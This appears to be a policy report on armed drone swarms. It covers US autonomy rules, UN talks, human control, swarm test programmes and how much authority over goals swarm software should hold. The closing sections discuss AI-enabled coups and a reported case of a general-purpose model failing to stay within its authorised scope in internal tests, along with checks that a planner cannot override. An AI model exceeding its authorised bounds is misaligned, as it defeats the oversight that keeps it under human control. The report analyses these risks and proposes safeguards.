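| Film these ten buildings with unarmed drones | Outside the directive |
| Destroy the three tanks I have marked | Semi-autonomous |
| Destroy that column of tanks, sharing out the targets | Semi-autonomous |
| Find and destroy every tank in this area | Autonomous, so it needs a special review |
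| Shoot down drones that attack the swarm, with an operator able to intervene | Autonomous but exempt from the special review |

One decision about a column of 20 tanks could thus send out 20 drones or 100. The definitions do not require the operator to match drones to targets, so software could decide which drone attacks which tank and replace any drone that crashes. But if another vehicle joins after the operator has selected the column, the definitions do not settle whether the decision covers that vehicle.

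A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes is reviewed as an autonomous weapon. Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can field it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Department of Defense to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

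Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator". A swarm's control software still cannot count as the operator, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. If the software chooses the targets, no operator has selected them, so the swarm is an autonomous weapon.

The exemption for self-defence could matter more for swarms. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles by selecting "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. A swarm that shoots down interceptor drones would qualify. It is less clear whether the exemption would let a swarm on its way to an airfield attack a missile launcher that threatened it. The exemption also requires an operator who can stop the engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, and a swarm has no such operator while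 its link is down.

The directive never mentions swarms, but it requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", a particular concern with swarms, and to test weapons against realistic enemy countermeasures. Designers must provide clear ways to switch functions off, but the directive does not specify whether the operator must be able to stop one drone while the rest continue.

### The rule for a weapon that loses its link

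The Department of Defense's earlier policy, a 2012 directive, explicitly required that if communications failed or became poor, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. For example, a drone that lost its link on the way to a marked tank could still attack that tank, but it could not choose another target if the tank had gone.

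Writers still cite this rule, but the 2023 text no longer contains it. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the policy without substantially changing it. Breaking Defense likewise reported that the revision imposed no major new limitations. The definitions partly replace the old rule on lost links, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact counts as autonomous and would normally need the special review. But designers of semi-autonomous weapons now have to infer what must happen when the link fails, which the old rule stated explicitly.

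Another clause, which applies to more than lost links, limits what a weapon may do without an operator. Weapons must complete an engagement within a time and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. If they cannot, they must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A weapon that has lost its link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement. This supports storing a time limit or a boundary on every drone in a swarm. But the clause does not settle whether the swarm may continue with other targets the operator had already approved.

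CODE's aircraft attacked unexpected simulated targets at Yuma while out of contact with their commander. If an armed swarm did the same, acting on permission given in advance, it would be an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definitions. That alone would not make it illegal, and senior officials could approve it.

The Pentagon may soon change these rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated directive appears to have become public, and the January 2023 text seems to remain in force. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that an earlier order told the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models and implied that the Pentagon would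 reassess previous restraints. That suggests looser rules, but the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command".

### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons. They have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on the elements of a possible instrument.

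Much of CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) repeated existing law. The draft would prohibit attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, require users to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and bar states from acquiring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It added a call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates had already argued about what that phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

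In their 2023 report, the experts had agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The limit on scale is the most relevant to swarms, but the experts did not put a number on it. Such a limit might restrict how many drones take part, how many targets they attack or how much they destroy. This choice matters because a swarm of 100 drones with one permitted target could do less harm than five drones with no limit on their attacks.

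The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but not everyone interpreted the text the same way. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standards and should not be read as "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the report would not require an operator to supervise each drone, or even to stay in contact with the swarm throughout an attack.

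The CCW's Review Conference in November did not settle whether any future rules will be legally binding. The experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Under the CCW's consensus procedure, a single country can block an agreement, so there may be no binding instrument in 2028 either.

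The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, regretted that the conference had not started treaty negotiations. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. In 2021, it proposed limits on duration, area and scale that would let people exercise judgement and control over a specific attack. The ICRC therefore wants people to control each attack, but not necessarily each drone. Its demands could still rule out many armed swarms. A swarm whose drones react only to their neighbours may be too unpredictable, and the ban on targeting people would prohibit any swarm from searching for enemy soldiers and attacking them by itself.

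### What "meaningful human control" would mean for a swarm

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition, still wants states to base new rules on it. The phrase can refer to control over a weapon, a target or an attack, and the operator of a swarm may have one kind of control without the others. For example, an operator might choose every target without controlling any drone, or steer a single drone without time to judge what it is about to hit.

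Two studies brought swarms into this debate. In one, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli claimed that people cannot directly control each drone in a swarm. If they are right, a treaty that required such control would amount to a ban on armed swarms. They focused instead on the kind of command people give and how the drones divide the work.

Verbruggen's 2019 paper is about the difficulty of ensuring human control over military swarms. Because the drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, an operator's approval of one drone's task may not determine what that drone does. An operator may approve drone 12 to attack a tank, but a second later the swarm may give drone 12 another job and send drone 30 to the tank. The swap matters little if people chose the tank, but if the software can also change targets, the approval gives the operator little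 control over what the swarm attacks.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, although the software that assigns targets may make the decision to strike. They want the updated directive to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Reviewers would then examine a swarm's controller as a weapon in its own right, even if each drone only followed the controller's instructions.

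This would close a possible loophole in which a manufacturer argues that each drone attacks the target it receives, as a guided missile does, and that only the software on the ground makes a choice. The loophole may be small, because the Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system already includes related equipment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Neither proposal would require a human decision for each drone. Bondar and Mande are not calling for a ban with their broader definition, since they also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

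### Soldiers, shells and swarms

Supporters of group control point out that commanders have always directed units. The law allows a captain to order 100 soldiers to take a hill without choosing where each one aims, and it allows an artillery officer to order 100 shells fired even though none can be steered afterward. A swarm gives its commander more control than artillery in one respect, because an operator with a working link can call drones back.

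Critics reply that a soldier can judge an order and refuse it. The law of armed conflict binds each of the captain's soldiers, and an order does not excuse a plainly unlawful act. If the captain has mistaken a hospital for a barracks, 100 soldiers have a chance to notice. A swarm replaces them with drones that all run the same software, so if one drone misidentifies an ambulance as a launcher, others probably will too.

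Soldiers are not always a reliable safeguard. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, partly because they do not act out of fear or anger. Each swarm would have to be tested to see whether it does. Even if a swarm made fewer mistakes than soldiers, there would still be the problem of who is responsible for them. A court can try a soldier who shoots a civilian, or a commander who knew of such crimes and failed to prevent them, but it cannot try software. A commander who had no reason to expect the swarm's mistake may have committed no crime.

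The comparison with shells fails for a different reason, which is that a shell does not choose its target. The gun crew picks a point, and the shells land around it in a pattern the crew can predict, so the officer can judge beforehand which buildings are in danger. An operator who orders a swarm to destroy every launcher in a town has chosen only a description of the targets, and the software decides which objects fit it.

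This distinction is less clear for some munitions, such as homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The 2023 directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the people who fire them follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. The missile selects the target, but from a small area and for a short time, so the person who fires it can predict fairly well what it will find. A swarm that searches a town for half an hour may encounter vehicles and people that were not there when the operator gave the order.

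Landmines are another weapon for which one human decision covers many later explosions, but the precedent does little to help supporters of armed swarms. Because mines harmed civilians, states placed special restrictions on them, and more than 160 states joined a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The comparison with military units therefore works when a swarm moves, spreads out or attacks targets that people have chosen. The software then divides up the task as a sergeant would. The comparison is much weaker when the software decides what counts as a target, because the swarm then has more choice than an artillery shell but none of a soldier's legal responsibility.

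### Which rules apply to each drone

| Rule or proposal | What it applies to | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Each attack | Whether to attack, after feasible checks, and whether to stop |
| US directive, 2012 version (replaced) | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | The targets, before the link failed |
| US directive, 2023 version | Weapon systems and the selection of targets | The target or specific group, unless the weapon qualifies as autonomous |
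| UN experts' texts, 2023 to 2026 (not binding as a treaty) | The use of autonomous weapons | Not settled beyond judgement and control that fit the context |
| ICRC proposal | Each specific attack | Enough to exercise judgement and control over that attack |

The old American rule on lost links came closest to addressing individual drones, because designers had to build it into the weapons on each platform. But it governed the choice of targets, not the drone's movements. The American rule that does limit how many drones a person may fly is a civilian one, which allows one per pilot.

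None of the military rules or proposals in the table sets a maximum number of drones per operator or a minimum time for judging a target. They also leave open how long an approval lasts after the swarm loses contact, and whether the operator must be able to stop one drone without stopping the others. An armed force that follows the 2023 directive could give one operator three drones or 300, depending on what its officials considered an appropriate level of human judgment.

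## How much authority over goals must the swarm controller hold?

Neither law nor policy fixes how many drones one person may direct, so the people who design and deploy a swarm must decide which choices to leave to its software. Having many drones is a strong reason to let software choose which ones to use, move them and replace those that crash, but a weak reason to let it choose the objective. A broken radio link can justify delegating more, and how much more depends on what people want the swarm to do while out of contact.

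### Ten decisions

The table assumes that one operator oversees the 100 drones in the town, some of which are now armed. "Yes" means that the mission would largely fail if people kept the decision for themselves.

| Decision | Do numbers force people to delegate it? | Does losing the link? | Can people settle it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which drone goes | Yes, when many drones need new jobs within minutes | Yes, if new jobs come up | Only for a fixed plan |
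| Its route | Yes | Yes, if obstacles or threats appear | Partly, with corridors and no-fly areas |
| Timing | Yes, when drones must act together | Yes, unless a clock or a foreseen event can trigger the action | Often |
| Replacement of losses | Yes, when losses come in bursts | Yes, unless gaps are acceptable | The rule, but not which drone replaces which |
| Choice of tactic | No, if the swarm works as a few groups | Only for events the plan does not cover | Yes, for foreseen events |
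| Choice of target within a permitted class | No, although many brief targets at once could | Only if the swarm is to attack targets nobody has picked | The class, area and ranking, but not an object nobody has seen |
| Start of an attack | No | Only if the attack cannot wait for contact | Yes, for targets people have identified |
| Extension of area or time | No | No | Yes, with a reserve for stated cases |
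| Change of objective | No | No | Yes, with a list of fallback objectives |
| Ending the mission | No | Yes, but a timer is enough | Yes |

The first four decisions have to be made more often as the number of drones grows. If each of the 100 drones needs a new job every five minutes, a 20-minute search involves 400 assignments. At 15 seconds each, these would take an operator 100 minutes. In the same search, the operator might change the swarm's tactic eight times, which would take two minutes at the same rate. With 200 drones there would be 800 assignments but still eight changes of tactic. This is why both OFFSET teams could leave the choice of tactics to people.

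Movement needs even faster decisions. Saffre and colleagues describe two drones that start 100 metres apart and fly towards each other at 10 metres per second, aiming to hover 50 metres apart. If they brake only when they reach that distance, they stop 40 metres apart. A swarm of 100 drones contains 4,950 pairs, and no operator could time the braking for all of them.

It is less clear whether the swarm controller needs the authority to replace lost drones. An operator could replace one crashed drone every few minutes by hand. But if a gun shoots down 20 drones in a minute, choosing the replacements one at a time would take the operator five minutes.

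The answer for tactics is "no" only if the operators have time to give the orders. If one operator splits the swarm into ten groups and changes each group's tactic eight times, the 80 orders would fill the whole 20 minutes. Adding a second operator would solve the problem, since each would then be busy half the time.

Whether people can choose the targets themselves depends on how many targets there are and how long they stay in view. A hundred drones hunting three launchers require three decisions about targets, and adding more drones doesn't change that. Defending a base against 50 attacking drones might require 50 such decisions in a minute, which could force people to let software choose. People could still decide in advance that the software may shoot only at drones, only over the base and only for the next hour.

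A long mission also adds a stream of small decisions, even for a swarm of only ten drones. Saffre and colleagues point out that a swarm patrolling an area for days has to balance recharging against visiting every part of it.

### What a lost link does and does not force

Link loss forces people to delegate the decisions a swarm must make while out of contact. It doesn't by itself determine how much they must delegate, because people determine what the swarm must decide when they choose its mission. A survey of fixed buildings leaves it much less to decide than a hunt for a moving launcher.

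A swarm that cannot reach its operator can always hold fire, stay inside its area and go home when its time is up, but the launcher may escape as a result. People can therefore still keep decisions such as when to fire if the link is lost, at the risk of missing targets. The exception is ending the mission, which cannot wait for contact because the batteries will run out, but a timer can handle that without any judgment.

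The entries for extending the area and changing the objective are "no" partly by definition. If people define a mission by an area and a time, it cannot fail because the swarm lacks permission to exceed them, though people may later wish they had defined the mission differently. The table therefore shows that software doesn't need to rewrite its own bounds because a swarm is large or out of contact, but it doesn't settle whether the disadvantages of fixed bounds are more than an army can accept.

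### Two orders for the same 100 drones

Suppose all 100 drones have cameras, 40 also carry warheads, and the town covers one square kilometre. One commander orders the swarm to search the town for 20 minutes, report and return. Another orders the same drones to keep the number of enemy launches as low as possible. In both cases air defences shoot down 60 drones after ten minutes, leaving 40, 16 of them armed.

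The first order gives each drone one hectare to search. By the time of the losses, the swarm has covered 50 hectares, and the surviving drones can cover 20 more in the ten minutes left. The software may choose which 20, or have the drones fly higher and see less detail if its settings allow that. It is not allowed to keep them there for the extra 15 minutes needed to finish. The operator receives a map with 30 hectares missing and decides whether to send more drones. The armed drones return with their warheads because nobody ordered an attack.

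The second order has no end point. Even after an hour without a launch, there is still reason to keep the drones there. After the losses, the order would allow the software to gather the surviving drones around the most likely launch sites, or to fly unarmed drones as decoys to draw fire. It would also allow the software to follow supply trucks out of the town and attack them, since a launcher without rockets cannot fire.

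The losses also change how much evidence the software needs before it attacks. Say a camera drone finds a covered truck that has a 60% chance of being a launcher. With 100 drones, the software can send a second one for a closer look, but with 40 it may have none to spare. If the order counts only launches, an attack is worthwhile because it may prevent some, and the order sets no penalty for destroying a civilian truck. Software working as its designers intended would attack even at 10% if there were no better target for the warhead.

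A commander can set fixed bounds on an objective order and still keep its goal open-ended. For example, the order could require the swarm to stay inside the town, stop after 20 minutes, and attack at most three vehicles, only with the operator's approval. The software would have goal-level authority, since it could switch between watching the roads and searching the streets without asking. But it could not respond to a bad result by staying longer than 20 minutes or attacking more than three vehicles.

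An order to reduce launches is harder to limit well than a search order. The commander has to anticipate and forbid every objectionable way to reduce launches, and might not think of attacks on supply trucks. A search order needs fewer prohibitions because it permits only one kind of activity.

The number of drones does not explain the difference between the two orders. An operator could give the 40 surviving drones individual orders in ten minutes instead of 25, so the losses weaken the argument that an operator has too little attention to control each drone. Under the open-ended order, however, the software makes more drastic choices after the same losses.

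### Golden Horde: a choice among set plays

The US Air Force tried a middle course in Golden Horde, a programme that fitted guided bombs with radios and software so they could divide up targets after release. Before the flight, people loaded a set of rules of engagement and a list of plays, which were behaviours the bombs could switch on or off as a group when certain conditions held. According to the defence publisher Janes, the system could select only from the set plays and could not violate the rules of engagement.

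The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes the first test, which was a partial failure. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their rules gave other targets a higher priority, so they passed over the jammer and jointly identified the two most important targets. But someone had loaded the weapons' software incorrectly, so the new target positions never reached the navigation system and both bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

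In this failure, the targeting software lost its connection to the steering software, and a default that people had set beforehand determined where the bombs landed. But people also have to load the file of rules, and if the mistake had affected that file, the bombs might have followed the wrong rules.

The team corrected the fault, checked the new software in simulations with real hardware and tried again with four bombs on 19 February 2021. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration*, the bombs identified a target that had appeared unexpectedly, followed their rules in assigning themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times.

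The last test, on 25 May 2021, involved six bombs from two aircraft. While they were in the air, a ground station sent them a new high-priority target, and two bombs made a synchronised attack on a single location, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021) reports. With a working link, a force can therefore change the priorities of bombs already in the air instead of leaving that decision to the swarm.

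Golden Horde's software had more authority than OFFSET's because it chose among tactics and targets without human approval, but it had no authority over the list of plays or the rules. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives speed as the reason for delegating these choices, since the weapons should respond to changes around them without human intervention in real time. The number of weapons was not the reason, because the tests involved only two, four and six bombs, few enough for one person to control.

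The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and used only approved plays. Under the Pentagon's directive, a bomb that attacked an unexpected target no operator had selected would not count as semi-autonomous, even if it met both conditions.

Three flights with 12 bombs in total show that the design can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it would choose the wrong target. The announcements give no error rate from other trials. The Air Force cancelled planned flights that would have added decoys to the swarm, and moved the programme towards a simulated test environment called the Colosseum.

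### One drone that picked its own target

In September 2026 the press reported a test strike in which software had chosen the target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, says the drone relied on a map that people had drawn. The test used a single drone, built by BAE Systems Bofors, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. NATO had not ordered the weapon, and its technology accelerator had only given Scaleout €100,000, training and access to test sites.

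Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the flight. Someone pressed a button to start the system, and a pilot stood by to take over. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, then detected and located several possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. It ran under limits that people had set and did not depend on communications.

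Only one drone was flying, so the number of drones cannot have been the reason to let software choose the target vehicle. Time was not a pressing reason either, since an operator taking 15 seconds to check and approve the choice would have lengthened the mission by about 5%. The remaining reason is jamming, because a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is more useful where the enemy blocks radio signals. But flying without needing a link is an easier test than flying through interference.

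Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the company's software chose among targets in what Tom's Hardware treats as a separate demonstration. The drone's camera software looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles. A formula scored every detected object on criteria that people can set for each mission, and the drone went after the one with the highest score. If a more important target came into view, it could switch without asking the operator. When it lost sight of a target, it flew to the last known position and looked again.

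The company does not give the weights, but invented ones can show what people settle beforehand and what they leave open. Suppose a launcher has a weight of 10 and a radar vehicle a weight of 6, and each target's score is its weight multiplied by the software's confidence that it has identified the target correctly. A possible launcher at 50% scores 5.0 and a probable radar vehicle at 90% scores 5.4, so the drone heads for the radar vehicle. If another look raises the confidence in the launcher to 60%, its score rises to 6.0 and the drone heads for the launcher instead.

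People chose the weights, and the software applied them to objects that nobody had seen when the mission began. A commander who approves such a mission has to understand what the weights imply. For example, the drone would have gone after the doubtful launcher from the start if the launcher weight had been 13 instead of 10.

A ranking also always puts some object first, even when every object is a farm vehicle. The designer therefore needs to set a minimum confidence below which the drone attacks nothing, and this limits the drone as the edge of the search area does. Scaleout's drone must meet a confidence threshold before it resumes pursuing a target it had lost. The company says its modules can also run separately, so an army could use the search without the attack.

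### The case for wider authority

The best argument for letting a swarm change its bounds is that an enemy can learn them. If the swarm always leaves after 20 minutes, the launcher's crew can wait in a garage for 22. If it never crosses the edge of town, they can park 100 metres outside. A bound may become useless within days, and during a long outage nobody can correct it.

Scharre writes that detailed instructions can be brittle when the battlefield changes quickly, and he gives the 1944 airborne landings in Normandy as an example. The drop scattered the paratroopers and wrecked the Allied plans. Yet small groups acting on a simple common purpose turned up all around the German positions, and the Germans found them almost impossible to counter.

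The Normandy example supports wide authority over tactics better than over objectives. The paratroopers improvised their methods but kept the same war aim. They could also judge the situation for themselves when their instructions did not fit it, which a swarm controller can do only as far as its designers foresaw.

Competition makes the argument harder to dismiss. Suppose an armed drone needs 45 seconds to reach a launcher that stays exposed for 50 seconds before driving back under cover. A drone sent at once will hit the launcher, but one held for 15 seconds while a human decides will arrive ten seconds late. If both sides know this, each has a reason to drop the human decision and might loosen its bounds only because it expects the enemy to, even if both would prefer that neither did.

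How strong that pressure is depends on how long launchers stay exposed. If they stay exposed for five minutes, the 15 seconds make no difference. The drone could also fly towards the launcher while the operator decides, so the check would cause a delay only if the drone arrived before the answer. Having people approve the attack and software handle the approach removes much of the apparent conflict between speed and human approval.

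Loose bounds also have military drawbacks, because an enemy can adapt to them just as it can to strict ones. An enemy who knows that a swarm attacks without checking can put out cheap decoys and let it waste its warheads. If a swarm with 16 armed drones treats every convincing plywood launcher as real, 16 such decoys are enough to disarm it.

There are already signs of pressure to give software control over its own bounds, but they don't show that armies have done so. The closest example is the Pentagon's request for target-recognition software that can change its confidence thresholds during a mission. If people set the threshold to limit mistaken attacks, software that can lower it by itself controls one of its own bounds. Software that can only raise the threshold, or must keep it within a range people have chosen, does not.

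Sweden's defence minister said that Saab's swarm system would normally have taken five years to develop, but that the country had greatly sped up the work over the previous 12 months, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*. The system had yet to be proven in realistic conditions. Faster development can leave less time to discover which bounds are missing.

### Flexible bounds that people still set

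An army that finds fixed bounds too costly has options short of letting software rewrite them.

Adding operators is the simplest option. Each person then has fewer groups to direct and fewer targets to judge, but this does not help a swarm that has lost its link to the operators.

Layered command goes further by dividing decisions between levels. Scharre describes software for strategy games in which some agents coordinated small squads, others moved several squads around, and a third layer decided things like when to attack. He suggests that people could take the top layer of a real swarm and leave the lower ones to software. A designer could add a rule that each layer may tighten the limits it receives but never loosen them. A squad of ten drones that detects the launcher leaving town would then have to request permission to follow it, which takes one short message that even a poor link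 can carry.

People can also approve attacks and leave all movement to the software. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* describes a test by Auterion in Florida in which the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. This arrangement scales well because the operator's work grows with the number of targets, not with the far larger number of movements.

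The software can either wait for an operator's consent before it acts, or go ahead unless the operator vetoes the action. Saffre and colleagues cite research in which operators performed better with a veto. For an attack under jamming, however, a veto is dangerous, because the software will go ahead if the operator's veto can't get through. A veto may be better for routes and search patterns, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but consent is safer for weapons.

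Finally, people can grant wider authority for a limited time, in a case they specify in advance. Before launch, a commander might allow up to ten drones to follow a launcher up to three kilometres out of town for five minutes, filming but not attacking, after which the old boundary applies again. This lets the swarm react to the launcher's escape during an outage without a general power to change its area. To keep the enemy from outwaiting the swarm, the commander could have each search last a random time between 20 and 35 minutes, batteries permitting.

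Each of these arrangements works only if someone foresaw the kind of event that occurs. In a long outage, an enemy may do something that fits none of the cases. People must decide in advance whether to accept that the swarm will fail at that task or give it wide authority and accept what it might do. A camera swarm that follows a launcher too far may lose a few drones, but an armed swarm that extends its own area may attack people no commander considered. The reason to let the launcher go is therefore much stronger when the swarm is armed.

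### One operator in place of many soldiers

Strict limits on what software may do don't protect against the person who sets them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seeking to seize power has so far needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who might refuse. If AI systems can do those people's work, a small group or even one leader may no longer need their consent.

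This concern applies to swarms. An attack with 100 separately piloted drones needs 100 pilots, any of whom can object or talk to a journalist, whereas one soldier can control 100 drones with Saab's system, according to the headline of the heise online article. Saab says it can train operators within a few days, which would make it easier to replace an operator who refuses an order.

For now, swarms reduce the number of people whose consent a force needs by less than the fall in operators suggests. The ground crew who launch the drones, change batteries and fit warheads can also refuse. Machines that store, launch and recharge drones would remove some of these people, so the number of operators alone is a poor measure of how many people must still agree.

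Narrowing the swarm controller's authority over goals does not reduce this danger and may even increase it, because a swarm that does exactly what its operator orders is ideal for an operator with bad intentions. A better safeguard is to divide authority among people. One officer could direct the swarm while only another could change its permitted area and targets, so that neither alone could send it against a parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to refuse to assist in coups. Present swarm software could not recognise a coup, but designers could program the drones not to enter certain places without several people's approval.

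The more people who must approve a change to the swarm's bounds, the longer a legitimate commander must wait to make one. If a new area or a new class of target required two approvals, but one operator could still decide tactics, the delay would affect only decisions that should be rare.

### When the planner is a general-purpose AI model

Bounds also fail if the software exceeds them, but the designs described so far give it few ways to do so. Golden Horde's bombs chose from a list, and Scaleout's drone scored vehicles with a formula. Such software can choose badly, for example by mistaking an ambulance for a launcher, but it cannot invent a new mission.

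A general-purpose AI model that turns plain-language orders into plans is different because it can propose steps that nobody listed. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not a swarm system, and the report does not establish how often a model directing drones would exceed its orders. The report is still a reason for caution about designs in which the bounds exist only as instructions to the planner. In such a design, the model has to interpret "Do not leave the town" just as it interprets the instruction to keep launches low.

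Designers can put the bounds in separate, simpler software that checks the planner's output. The flight controller can reject any waypoint outside the permitted area, and the weapon can stay locked unless it holds an approval that has not expired. This works only if the planner cannot alter those settings or issue approvals to itself, and only for bounds that simple software can check. The software can use a clock to check whether 20 minutes have passed and a position sensor to check whether a drone has crossed a line, but it cannot use either to determine whether a truck under a tarpaulin is a launcher.
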